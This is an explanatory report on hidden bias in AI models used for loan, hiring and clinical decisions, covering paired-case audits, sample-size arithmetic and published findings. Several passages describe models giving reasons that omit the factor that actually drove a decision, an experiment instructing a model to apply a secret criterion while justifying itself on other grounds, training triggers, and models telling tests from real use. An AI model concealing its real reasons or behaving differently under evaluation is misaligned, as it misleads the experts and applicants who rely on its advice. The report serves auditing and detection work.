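# Hidden bias and hard-to-detect errors in generative AI used to support expert decisions

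## What hidden bias in decision support is

Generative models, AI systems that produce text, images or code, now help with decisions that a human expert formally makes, such as whether to operate, whom to interview or which loan to grant. This use is called decision support. A hidden bias is a systematic shift in the model's advice that neither reading individual answers nor running the usual benchmark tests would reveal.

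In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to act as a loan officer and gave it two applications that were identical except for one sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. The model refused one and approved the other, and neither explanation mentioned religion. Both explanations were based on the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, which was the same in both applications. The model treated the ratio as an insurmountable concern when it refused the loan, but as a concern outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness when it approved it. A credit manager who read only one of these explanations would see an ordinary judgement call.

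### How developers make a generative model, and what experts do with it

Most of these models are large language models, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. In pretraining, the first of two main training stages, the model processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, until it predicts the next token well. Most of that text comes from the web. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, describes Dolma, one of the few training sets published in full. It contains three trillion tokens, 85.3% of them from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages. Patterns that are common in the text become common in the output and rare ones stay rare, so a model can acquire a preference without anyone writing it in.

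*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that the model produced at this stage tends to reproduce whatever its training data contained, including harmful and biased passages. Post-training turns it into a usable assistant. Developers train it further on chosen examples, which for a medical product might be a large set of radiology images. They also ask people to rank alternative answers, and use the combined rankings to build a second model that scores answers as the raters would. Then they adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. For mathematics and code, a program can check the result and supply the score instead. Bias can enter at any of these steps. For instance, if raters prefer confident prose, the model can learn to write confidently.

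Outsiders can seldom check the training data for bias. Barolo notes that makers of commercial models usually disclose little more than the size of the corpus and its main sources, and even companies that release a model's weights mostly keep the data private.

Experts use the finished model in roughly four ways, and a slant would work differently in each. The most studied is the recommendation. Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, took 107 cases that specialists at a South Korean hospital had discussed and asked four models to choose between surgery, chemotherapy, radiation, surveillance and further tests. Here the expert can at least compare the model's choice with their own. When a model summarizes a long record, the slant may lie in what it leaves out, which an expert who relies on the summary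 never sees. When a model writes a draft, it sets the wording and framing that the expert then edits. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* lists hospital discharge summaries and replies to patients among the texts that models have drafted. The fourth use is analysis by an agent, a model with tools such as a web browser and memory that plans and carries out a series of steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that agents work with much less human oversight. Each choice of what to search for and which document to open can introduce a slant, and the expert may read only the final report.

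The loan test covers the simplest form of recommendation, a yes or a no. Bias may not be the same size in summaries or in an agent's research.

### Error, invention, bias and unfairness

Four things that can be wrong with a model's advice are easy to run together. They call for different remedies.

Random error is the simplest kind of error. A language model draws each token from a probability distribution, so the same question can produce different answers. Jo and colleagues gave every cancer case to every model four times, each time in a new session. The later answers named a different treatment from the first in 12.8% of repeats for Gemini 3 Pro and 30.2% for GPT-4o. On hospital cases with no single right answer, *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* found that models changed their advice up to 40% of the time on identical input.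 This is alarming for the patient concerned, but the errors need not lean in any direction. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes random error, which may distort a single result but balances out on average, from bias, which distorts results systematically.

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, puts the difference into a small equation. On a log-odds scale (a way of stretching probabilities so that effects can be added),

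judged quality = true quality + bias × feature + noise.

The feature might be a sentence about religion, coded 1 if present and 0 if absent. The evaluator adds the same bias every time the feature appears, while the noise varies randomly from one judgement to the next. Averaging many judgements therefore shrinks the noise but not a bias that all the evaluators share. Arbuzov considers twelve evaluators whose individual biases have a correlation of 0.9, as they might after similar training. Averaging their judgements cuts the noise to 0.29 of a single evaluator's, but reduces the bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would.

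Measuring a bias therefore means subtracting the noise first. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) does this for models that act as judges, counting how many verdicts change beyond chance when a researcher alters something that should not matter, such as the position of an answer. Averaged over twelve tests, the median for five models from 2026 was 9.7 verdicts in 100, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o, from 2024, and 14.0 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. On this evidence, newer models still have the problem.

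Invented facts, usually called hallucinations, are a separate problem from hidden bias. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from patterns in language. Their analysis predicts that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained will invent at least a fifth of such dates. They argue that post-training often fails to fix this because most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing scores better on average. A reader can catch an invented date by looking it up, but a biased recommendation may contain no false statements for fact-checking to find.

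Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" descriptively, for any systematic shift in decisions that an attribute of the input causes, and leave others to judge whether the shift is unfair. That judgement is difficult for some of the shifts they found. Two models approved more loans when the applicant wrote formally, and another preferred job candidates who knew Spanish for a post that did not call for it. A bank or an employer might find either preference defensible or unacceptable, and approval counts cannot show which view is right. The definition also covers shifts in either direction, including one in the religion test that favoured applicants from minority religions by 3.7 percentage points over 2,500 applications.

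Researchers sometimes call such faults "misbehaviour", a word that describes the output and implies no intent. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, define the biases they measure as statistical associations and explicitly do not attribute consciousness or intent to the models. The developer need not have intended harm either. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026), in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, describes an older, non-generative program for managing care that systematically underestimated the needs of Black patients because it relied on predicted cost. People can also introduce bias deliberately, and the expert using the output then faces the same problem.

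### Four ways a fault can stay hidden

Bias can be visible only in the pattern across many decisions, where someone reviewing a single case cannot detect it. *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* covers 30,618 decisions about which patient should receive a scarce resource. The prompts stated that the patients had equal clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit, so any single choice was as defensible as its opposite. Yet across all seven scenarios, the model was more likely to select women and less likely to select people in high-status occupations.

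**The stated reasoning omits the real factor.** Many current models write out a chain of thought, the reasoning that comes with or before the answer, but this is itself an output and may not show how the model decided. Arcuschin and colleagues call a factor that affects the decision but doesn't appear among the stated reasons an unverbalised bias. In one of their pairs of applications, the applicant is a janitor with an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 found the income implausible for a janitor, raised possible fraud and refused. When it described him as African American, the model called the income strong and approved. Both remarks about the income are reasonable, so the bias is hard to detect from either response alone. Where a change of ethnicity flipped the decision, the reasoning cited ethnicity in 1.7% of cases.

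**The fault appears only under certain inputs.** When Arcuschin and colleagues adapted an earlier study of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they found six significant biases in English, one in Arabic and none in Russian. An auditor who tested the model only in Russian would have found no significant bias. The condition can also be introduced deliberately. In another experiment, they added an instruction before the loan task that told a model to approve or refuse by a secret criterion and justify its decisions on financial grounds alone. Anyone who tested the same model without that instruction would miss the resulting bias. Changing a model's output at the time of use, as this instruction did, is called steering. Training can have a similar effect by tying a behaviour to a cue in the input, called a trigger, so that the behaviour appears only when the cue is present.

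**Standard tests can miss hidden bias.** *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations* notes that most published tests of medical models use questions with a clear right answer. A bias that affects choices between two acceptable answers does not lower a model's score on such tests. Tests for overt prejudice can miss it too. Jia and colleagues note that many mainstream models pass those tests. They then made ten models, current in early 2025, assign words such as "compliant" and "non-compliant" to one of two groups of patients. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no stereotyped association, the models averaged 0.61 for race and 0.56 for socioeconomic status. The test forces a choice that no clinician would ask for, so the scores are a poor guide to the size of any effect on a ward. But they do show that a clean result on the explicit tests is weak reassurance. The *International AI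 Safety Report 2026* raises a more general concern, that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

A hidden fault matters more if it is persistent, meaning that it survives later training, correction or repeated review. Later training often builds on a bias instead of removing it. According to *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, biases in the pretraining data pass unnoticed into every adaptation of the model. Telling the model about the bias may not help much either. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models displayed loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, even when the prompt described it as a bias. Asking the same model to review its answer, in Arbuzov's terms, introduces new noise and repeats the old bias. A different model is a better reviewer, but only to the extent that its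 errors differ from those of the first.

### From a fault to a changed decision

A hidden bias does harm only if the model has the bias, it appears in real cases with the inputs that experts actually supply, the expert does not catch it, and the model's advice changes the decision.

Some invented figures show how much a bias's effect can shrink between the first condition and the last. Suppose a bias changes 37 recommendations in every 1,000 when the file mentions the applicant's religion. If only three in ten real files mention religion, the bias changes about 11 recommendations per 1,000. If loan officers overrule half of those for their own reasons, five or six applicants get a different decision. But a single model may advise on every application a bank receives, or on those of several banks. Arbuzov makes the same point about an interviewer who sees all of an employer's applicants and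 so biases every hire in the same direction. Among human staff, biases at least vary from person to person.

Each kind of study tests only part of this chain. A paired-case test, which runs the same case twice with one feature changed, provides evidence about the first condition. It provides evidence about the second only to the extent that its cases resemble real ones. The loan applications were synthetic, and the software that varied them could produce odd combinations, such as a Hindu applicant called Miguel Garcia. Training experiments show that a given kind of data can create a fault, but not whether any model in use has it. Trials with experts address the third and fourth conditions, including automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny, but researchers often plant the errors in these trials. The research also has gaps. The diabetes review found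 no study that had measured automation bias for this kind of decision support in endocrinology.

Evidence from real clinics can be just as incomplete. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which researchers checked whether a chatbot's assessments had carried over into doctors' notes. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But the comparison looked for any overall change in the notes, so it could easily have missed a shift in a few cases per hundred. It also didn't test whether doctors would resist a chatbot with a known bias.

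## The statistical argument: why reading outputs one at a time misses a bias

The reason a bias can escape a careful expert who reads every decision is mostly arithmetic.

Suppose a model recommends approval for 50% of loan applicants from one group and 54% from another, although the two groups are equally creditworthy. A loan officer who sees 50 applicants from each group in a week will see, on average, 25 approval recommendations for the first group and 27 for the second. But chance alone typically moves the difference between those counts by about five in either direction, so the officer can learn almost nothing from a shortfall of two, even if he keeps a tally.

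### How many cases the officer would need

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of cases that an auditor needs. With equal numbers in the two groups it becomes

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of cases in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. The z values depend on how much risk of error the auditor accepts. By convention that is a 5% chance of reporting a gap that doesn't exist (the significance level) and an 80% chance of finding one that does (the power). Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, list the matching z values as 1.960 and 0.842. The steps are then:

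- (1.960 + 0.842)² = 7.85
- 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.54 × 0.46 = 0.4984
- (0.50 − 0.54)² = 0.0016
- n = 7.85 × 0.4984 / 0.0016 ≈ 2,445

At ten applicants from each group a day, the officer would need about 245 days, roughly a working year, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the gap. After one month, with 200 applicants from each group, the chance is about one in eight. In roughly one month out of five, the disadvantaged group would have the higher approval rate.

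The size of the gap matters a great deal. As Hickey and colleagues point out, halving it quadruples the number of cases required.

| Approval rates | Cases needed in each group | Time at ten of each a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 52% | about 9,800 | four working years |
| 50% and 54% | about 2,445 | one working year |
| 50% and 60% | about 385 | eight weeks |
| 50% and 70% | about 90 | two weeks |

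These figures assume that half the applicants come from each group. If the disadvantaged group supplies only a tenth of them, detecting the 4-point gap takes about 13,600 total applications, or more than two and a half years at 20 a day. For very small groups, no gap is large enough to count as evidence of bias. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates the lowest refusal rate that would count as evidence for a group of a given size. If a model refuses half of all applicants and a group has four members, even four refusals prove little, because chance alone would produce them one time in 16.

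Real applicants also differ in merit. If one group has more debt on average, that could explain a 4-point gap. To rule this out, the officer would have to compare applicants who are alike in debt, income and everything else that should count. Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026), in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, give the example of a Muslim applicant who fails to get a flat. Religion may be the reason, or the successful applicant may have documented sounder finances. Often there is no comparable case to show which explanation is right. Someone who sees a civil servant treat an immigrant rudely may not know how that official treats everyone else, and an officer reading a single loan file is in much the same position.

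Knowing the correct standard doesn't fully solve this. Jakob and colleagues taught online participants a rule for which employees deserved a pay raise, and let them continue only once they could apply it reliably. The participants then reviewed 256 decisions by a fictional panel and flagged any that looked biased. They were more likely to flag decisions that fitted the familiar pattern of discrimination, in which women lose out or men gain, whether the decisions were fair or unfair. The participants were not professional reviewers, and the panel was presented as human. Still, the result suggests that reviewers would be less suspicious of a slant in an unfamiliar direction, or one based on something like writing style.

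### Running the same case twice

Testing pairs of cases that differ only in the applicant's group avoids most of these difficulties, because both cases in a pair have the same merit. This is hard to do with a human official, who may remember the file, but easy with a model.

In most pairs the two answers will agree. The evidence of bias lies in the pairs where they differ, called discordant pairs. Some flip one way (approved only as a member of group A) and some the other (approved only as a member of group B). If group membership has no systematic effect, each flip is as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, checks whether the split is too uneven for a fair coin. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, write the test statistic as

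χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

using slightly different symbols, where b and c are the numbers of flips in each direction. When there is no bias, a value above 3.84 turns up about 5% of the time.

Now suppose that 6% of pairs flip in favour of one group and 2% in favour of the other. The gap in approval rates is 4 points, as before. Stata's *power pairedproportions*, a manual page for a statistics program, gives a formula for the number of pairs, which with the same two z values is

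n = [1.960 × √d + 0.842 × √(d − g²)]² / g²

where d is the share of pairs that flip either way (0.08) and g is the difference between the two directions (0.04). The bracket comes to 0.554 + 0.236 = 0.790, and 0.790² / 0.0016 gives about 390 pairs. The auditor should expect roughly 23 flips one way and 8 the other, for which χ² is 15² / 31, or 7.3. So 780 answers from the model replace nearly 4,900 real applications.

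The paired test needs fewer cases because it removes the differences between applicants. In the officer's tally, strong and weak applications arrive at random, and their variation hides the gap. In the paired test, an application so strong that the model approves both versions adds no noise. The advantage is smaller if the model's answers are unstable. If random variation raised the flips to 16% of pairs in one direction and 12% in the other, the gap would still be 4 points, but the auditor would need about 1,370 pairs.

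One flipped pair is also weak evidence of a general bias, because a quarter of all flips in the example go against the overall trend. When there are few flips, the result can even depend on the formula used. Fagerland and colleagues discuss a study of 21 children before and after a stem cell transplant, in which seven changed in one direction and one in the other. The usual version of McNemar's test gives a probability of 0.034 for so uneven a split, which passes the 5% threshold, while the "exact" version gives 0.070, which doesn't. Fagerland and colleagues recommend a compromise, the mid-p version, which gives 0.039.

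An auditor who doesn't know where the bias lies has to test many features, and each test adds another chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, twenty tests at the 5% level on a model with no bias would produce at least one false alarm about 64% of the time. Arcuschin and colleagues correct for this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of features tested. With 20 features, the example would need about 740 pairs per feature instead of 390. That many pairs are still easy to run through a model, but they won't reveal a bias involving a feature that the auditor never thought to vary.

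### Outcomes that nobody sees

Loan outcomes may not expose the bias. If the model recommends a bad loan, the bank finds out when the borrower defaults. But if the model wrongly recommends a refusal, there is no loan, and the bank never learns that the applicant would have repaid it.

Past decisions hide the true outcome in some of the cases. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes this as the problem of selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) sets out the standard example, bail. If a court keeps a defendant in jail, it can't observe whether the defendant would have failed to appear for trial. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes the same gap in child welfare, where agencies see some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for the cases they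 chose to investigate.

Selective labels can even make a biased lending model look good. If the model applies a stricter financial standard to one group, the members it approves will tend to repay more reliably than other borrowers. A manager who looks only at defaults would see an excellent record for that group, and the data would not include the people wrongly refused.

Statisticians can try to fill in the missing outcomes from similar cases that went the other way. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives such estimates, but its most precise results require that the recorded facts explain who was selected and that every type of case had some chance of selection. The first assumption fails if a judge acts on something not in the file, and the second fails if a bank always refuses a certain type of applicant. De-Arteaga and colleagues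 argue that standard corrections often fail even when the file is complete. They propose filling some of the gaps using cases on which experts consistently agree. That seems risky when the experts agree because they all took advice from the same model.

### Rare faults and the reviewer's attention

Some biased recommendations do contain a visible flaw, such as a weak reason for a refusal. The officer could catch these, but they may be rare, and people are worse at finding rare things, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the original experiment, in which Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

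Expertise offers limited protection against missing rare problems. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. The comparison is imperfect because the six knew that the second session was a study. But all six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so at least those seven were visible.

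*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that when targets become rare, people change how much evidence they want before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets hardly changes. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts in how much evidence people want, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

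It is uncertain how far this carries over to reading a model's advice. These studies used visual searches, and the shift was larger when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. Reviewers of loan recommendations seldom get that feedback. Caruso and colleagues also describe classification experiments without feedback in which people instead began to count more borderline items as the rare kind. The low-prevalence effect is a plausible extra obstacle for reviewers, but the sample-size argument doesn't depend on it.

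### One model behind many experts

*Monocultural Biases* (2026) cites a large study to show how much bias varies among human decision-makers. Researchers sent fictitious applications to US employers. On average, the employers contacted Black applicants slightly less often than white ones, but the gap varied widely among employers. Someone whom one firm treats unfairly can therefore apply to another.

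If firms share a model, an applicant wrongly refused by one may well be refused by the next. Suppose each of five lenders wrongly refuses one good applicant in ten. If their errors are independent, all five wrongly refuse only one good applicant in 100,000. If they all follow the same model and it gives each of them the same answer, the figure is one in ten. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that different models also tend to make the same mistakes, so buying from different suppliers helps less than one might expect. Overlapping training data is one likely cause.

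A shared model also makes it harder for reviewers to detect bias by comparing officers. An officer who refuses unusually many applicants from one group stands out when colleagues decide for themselves, but if they all follow the same model's advice, their approval rates for that group shift together.

### Where the argument does not apply

A doctor can catch a gross error by reading a single output, such as a recommendation to give a patient ten times the normal dose. An attentive reviewer can also detect large gaps, as the bottom row of the table indicates. Reading can also reveal a factor that is openly stated in the output, as applicants' demographics often were when Arcuschin and colleagues tested Grok 4.1 Fast.

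The argument also concerns reviewers who see only their own cases. If 100 officers at a bank each see ten applicants a day from each group, the bank can pool their files and have 2,445 from each group by the third day. A shared model spreads a bias widely, but the bias can also be found sooner if somebody combines the records and allows for differences in merit. How they arrange the records matters too. In *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination*, participants studied qualifications and salaries in ten departments of an imaginary company. They easily spotted discrimination when the better-qualified sex was paid less within a department, but found it harder to detect when no department showed such a reversal.

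Outcome data can also help when the outcome is visible regardless of the decision. For example, if specialists later label every scan in a hospital's archive, an analyst can compare the model's error rates across patient groups without the problem of selective labels. This requires more cases than comparing approval rates. In an income-prediction example, Singh and colleagues needed about 1.6 times as many to test for a gap between groups in how often the model correctly identified positive cases.

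Case-by-case review and auditing therefore test different things. The loan officer can judge whether a recommendation is reasonable for the applicant in front of him. An auditor can estimate, over many applications, whether the model would have advised differently if the applicants had belonged to another group. More careful reading by the officer is a poor substitute for the audit. The officer is still needed, because a model that treats both versions of every application alike can still recommend refusing someone who should get the loan, and only a person reading that file would notice.

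## Paired-case tests of existing models

Researchers have run paired cases through dozens of models, most often in medicine. Several large audits found that the models' advice changed with a patient's income, housing or identity. Some careful tests from 2026 found no such effect, or one too small to matter to a patient. The results differ partly because the researchers asked different questions and signalled the patient's group in different ways.

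### Large audits in medicine

Mahmud Omar and colleagues published the best-known audit in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave each of 1,000 emergency department cases 32 different patient backgrounds, kept the clinical details the same, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations from nine models. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, a summary from the researchers' own institution, the models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and no further testing more often for low-income patients. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* adds that patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ were much more likely to be recommended urgent care, an invasive procedure or a mental health evaluation, even without a clinical need for it. Changing the prompt reduced the bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o, but did not remove it.

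*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) is a smaller study that tested ten models on 100 cases, which an OpenAI model wrote and two senior specialists checked. Each case had a control version with no demographic details and 33 versions that added some. The models answered four questions about every version, including whether the patient needed an endoscopy and whether to refer the patient for mental health care, giving 136,000 answers in all. Differences were most frequent on the mental health question. Compared with the control, the odds ratio for a referral was 1.63 for homeless Black patients, 1.50 for Black transgender women and 1.49 for patients on low incomes.

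An odds ratio is hard to interpret without a base rate. If a model refers 20% of control patients, the odds are 0.25, and an odds ratio of 1.63 raises them to 0.41, a referral rate of 29%. If it refers only 2%, the same ratio raises the rate to about 3%.

*Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same design, with 12 models and 2.04 million answers, and found the opposite result for some of the same groups. The models recommended a mental health referral 12.2 percentage points less often for Black transgender women than for the control, and 7.7 points less often for homeless patients. Low-income patients got 4.0 points more recommendations for brain imaging, although in the emergency cases high-income patients got more recommendations for scans. Omar worked on all three studies, so differences between research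 groups probably don't explain the conflicting results. The patients' complaint or the choice of models may explain them. A hospital that told its model to make fewer mental health referrals because of the gastroenterology result could make things worse for patients with dizziness.

Tessler and colleagues also found that the gaps shrank when a case contained clearer diagnostic information. Models seem to rely more on the description of the patient when the clinical facts are less clear.

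Bias can also lack a consistent direction within a single study. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, tested three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan, on 19 teaching cases. They varied the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance in 32 combinations and ran each version of each case 25 times on each model, for 45,600 answers. In 11 of the 19 cases, changing the patient's details altered how high the models ranked the diagnosis that experts preferred. Sex mattered most often, in eight cases. But apart from a small advantage for insured patients, no group consistently did better.

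The same models were more consistent in their judgments about hospital transfers and patients' relationships. They recommended transfer to another hospital more often for ethnic minorities, the uninsured and people on low incomes, which Liu and colleagues interpreted as a possible refusal to treat. In a separate set of 51,039 ratings, the models judged patients with more education, higher incomes or insurance to have healthier relationships with other people.

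The largest effects come from *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, the audit of 30,618 choices between patients with equal clinical need. Each prompt described two patients, and a GPT-5 chat model had to pick one. The patients differed in up to eight attributes at once, including donations to the hospital and friendship with its leaders, and a regression estimated the effect of each. Because clinical need was equal, a patient should be chosen half the time regardless of these attributes. Being Indigenous instead of White raised that rate to 80.7%, and being Black instead of White raised it to 66.3%. A high-status job lowered it by 19.5 percentage points compared with hourly service work, and friendship with the hospital's leaders lowered it by 19.4 points. Being 90 instead of 60 lowered it by 8.9 points.

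These figures probably overstate what would happen on a real waiting list. The model could not call the case a tie or suggest drawing lots, so any detail could become the tiebreaker. Even the order of the patients affected the result, with the model choosing the one listed first in 76.6% of comparisons. The audit is good evidence of which patients this model favored when they were otherwise alike, but much weaker evidence of how often that preference would decide who gets treatment.

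### Drafts and summaries

A yes or a no is easy to count. Comparing two pieces of prose takes more work, and fewer researchers have tried it.

In *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases*, Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write 9,600 nursing care plans, 100 for each of 96 patient profiles. The scenario was always the same: a heart patient becomes upset and insults a nurse after failed attempts to insert an intravenous line. Two researchers coded every plan for eight themes. Plans for older patients were 1.62 times as likely to include family support and 1.33 times as likely to include pain management. Plans for low-income patients were 0.90 times as likely to suggest changes to the patient's surroundings. Many nurses would defend including family support more often for older patients, but few would defend the difference by income.

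Two senior cardiology nurses then rated 500 of the plans from 1 to 5. The average was 4.47, so a nurse reading any one plan would probably have thought it good. Yet plans for urban patients scored 0.22 higher on completeness and 0.14 higher on applicability than plans for rural patients, though 0.09 lower on safety. The test used only one scenario, so it is hard to say whether the same gaps would appear for a stroke or a broken hip.

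*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used real records, which is rare in this field. Social workers had written them about 617 older people who received care from a London council. Rickman used Meta's Llama 3 to create a gender-swapped version of each record and discarded pairs whose sentences no longer matched in length. He also removed texts whose meaning would change with the swap, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy or domestic violence. Four models then summarized both versions. Because the paired records had the same content apart from gender, any systematic difference between the summaries had to come from the summarizing model.

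Google's Gemma produced clear differences between summaries about men and women. Terms for physical health appeared 15,065 times for men and 14,391 times for women, a gap of about 5%, and the gap for mental health terms was about 8%. The word "complex" appeared 167 times for men and 105 times for women, typically in the phrase "complex medical history". In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned "health complications". In another pair, one summary described a man with a complex medical history, and the other described a woman living alone in a town house.

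None of this was false. Rickman searched all four models' summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 instances of a diagnosis that was missing from the original record. The differences came mainly from what Gemma left out of the women's summaries.

Llama 3, a model of similar size and age, showed no significant gender difference in themes or in any single word. A council could have avoided this bias by choosing Llama 3, but it would have known to do so only if somebody had tested both models. Both models are small and date from 2024, and the records were at most 500 words long. Rickman didn't test whether the wording would change how much care a woman receives, though that seems a reasonable worry when councils allocate care by need.

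### Searching for biases that nobody has proposed

In all these audits, the researchers chose which features to vary. Arcuschin and colleagues automated that choice. Their program works in five steps:

1. It sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts and takes three from each group.
2. A language model reads those 30 applications and proposes features that might affect the decision, such as the applicant's gender or tone of writing. It doesn't see any of the tested model's answers.
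3. For each feature, a language model writes two versions of an application, one with the feature and one without it. Another model acts as a judge and rejects features whose two versions differ in other ways. It rejected 42% of them.
4. The program drops any feature that the tested model openly cites as a reason in more than 30% of its answers. It checks this first on the original applications, and later on the pairs in which the decision flipped.
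5. It runs the remaining pairs in rounds, starting with 20 applications from each group and doubling the number each time. After each round it applies McNemar's test, with a threshold corrected for the number of features.

The program stops testing a feature early if the evidence is overwhelming or if the chance of reaching significance falls below 1%. The evidence threshold is far stricter in early rounds to allow for repeated testing. Stopping early saves about a third of the cost.

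Arcuschin and colleagues applied this to seven models from 2025 and three tasks: choosing whom to interview for a software engineering job, approving loans and admitting students. The table counts only the unverbalised biases.

| Task | Applications | Models with a gender effect | Models with a race or ethnicity effect | Size of effects (points) | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 2.7 to 5.1 | Spanish ability (1 model) |
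| Loans | 2,500 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 1.5 to 6.0 | English proficiency (3), formal tone (2), minority religion (1) |
| Admissions | 1,500 | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 2.6 to 6.0 | none |

Every gender effect favoured women, and every race or ethnicity effect favoured the minority group. The typical hiring effect was 3 to 5 percentage points, so presenting 1,000 candidates as women would produce 30 to 50 more interviews than presenting the same candidates as men. Karvonen and Marks had earlier found effects of 6 to 12 points on the same CVs, using features they chose by hand. Arcuschin and colleagues think their figures are lower because their models reasoned before answering, which Karvonen and Marks had found to reduce the bias.

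The loan refusal described at the start of the report came from this search. Claude Sonnet 4's 3.7-point preference for minority religions amounts to about 92 extra approvals over the 2,500 pairs. If religion had no effect, an imbalance that large would occur about once in a million tests. The model cited religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the pairs where its decision changed. For the other six models, the program excluded religion because they cited it too often.

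This last detail matters when ranking models by these results, since a model can have few entries in the table because the feature had no effect or because the model cited it. Grok 4.1 Fast had no unverbalised bias in admissions, but the program had dropped 87% of the features because Grok cited them. Grok sometimes counted an applicant's background in their favour, on the grounds of diversity.

To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour applicants on 20 grounds, either secretly or openly. The method detected 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. The step that determines whether a model has cited a feature is less reliable. It agreed with human readers in 84% of a sample of 100 and tended to report citations where the readers found none, which would make the method miss hidden biases more often than it reports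 false ones.

Results also vary somewhat from run to run. In five runs on one model, a gender effect appeared every time and an English proficiency effect appeared four times. About a third of the reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, so the smaller effects are better treated as leads for further testing. If the model that proposes features to test misses some, an expert can add them. A white-box audit, which inspects the internals of the model being tested, may not need a list of features.

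### Dialect, names and tone

Many audits state the patient's or applicant's group outright, but real files often only hint at it. Developers also train models to be careful with explicit labels, so testing with hints might reveal a bias that testing with labels doesn't.

In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models text in African American English or standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked for judgements about the speaker. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, summarise the finding as covertly racist decisions from dialect alone. The models Hofmann's team tested are now old. The nearest evidence from newer models is the loan results, where three of the seven models approved applications that showed good English more often, by 2.1 to 4.8 points. But weak English is not the same as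 a dialect, so it is unclear whether current models still judge African American English as the older ones did.

The evidence is stronger that current models react to how somebody else writes about a person. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia. They wrote each note in neutral language, then swapped in phrases like those doctors use when they doubt or blame a patient. For example, they changed a note that a man "still has 10/10 pain" to say that he "is insisting" that he does. They kept test results and vital signs the same. All nine models leaned towards less intensive treatment when given the stigmatizing version. One stigmatizing sentence was enough to change decisions, and adding more changed them further. Having the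 model first rewrite the note in neutral terms did little to reduce this effect.

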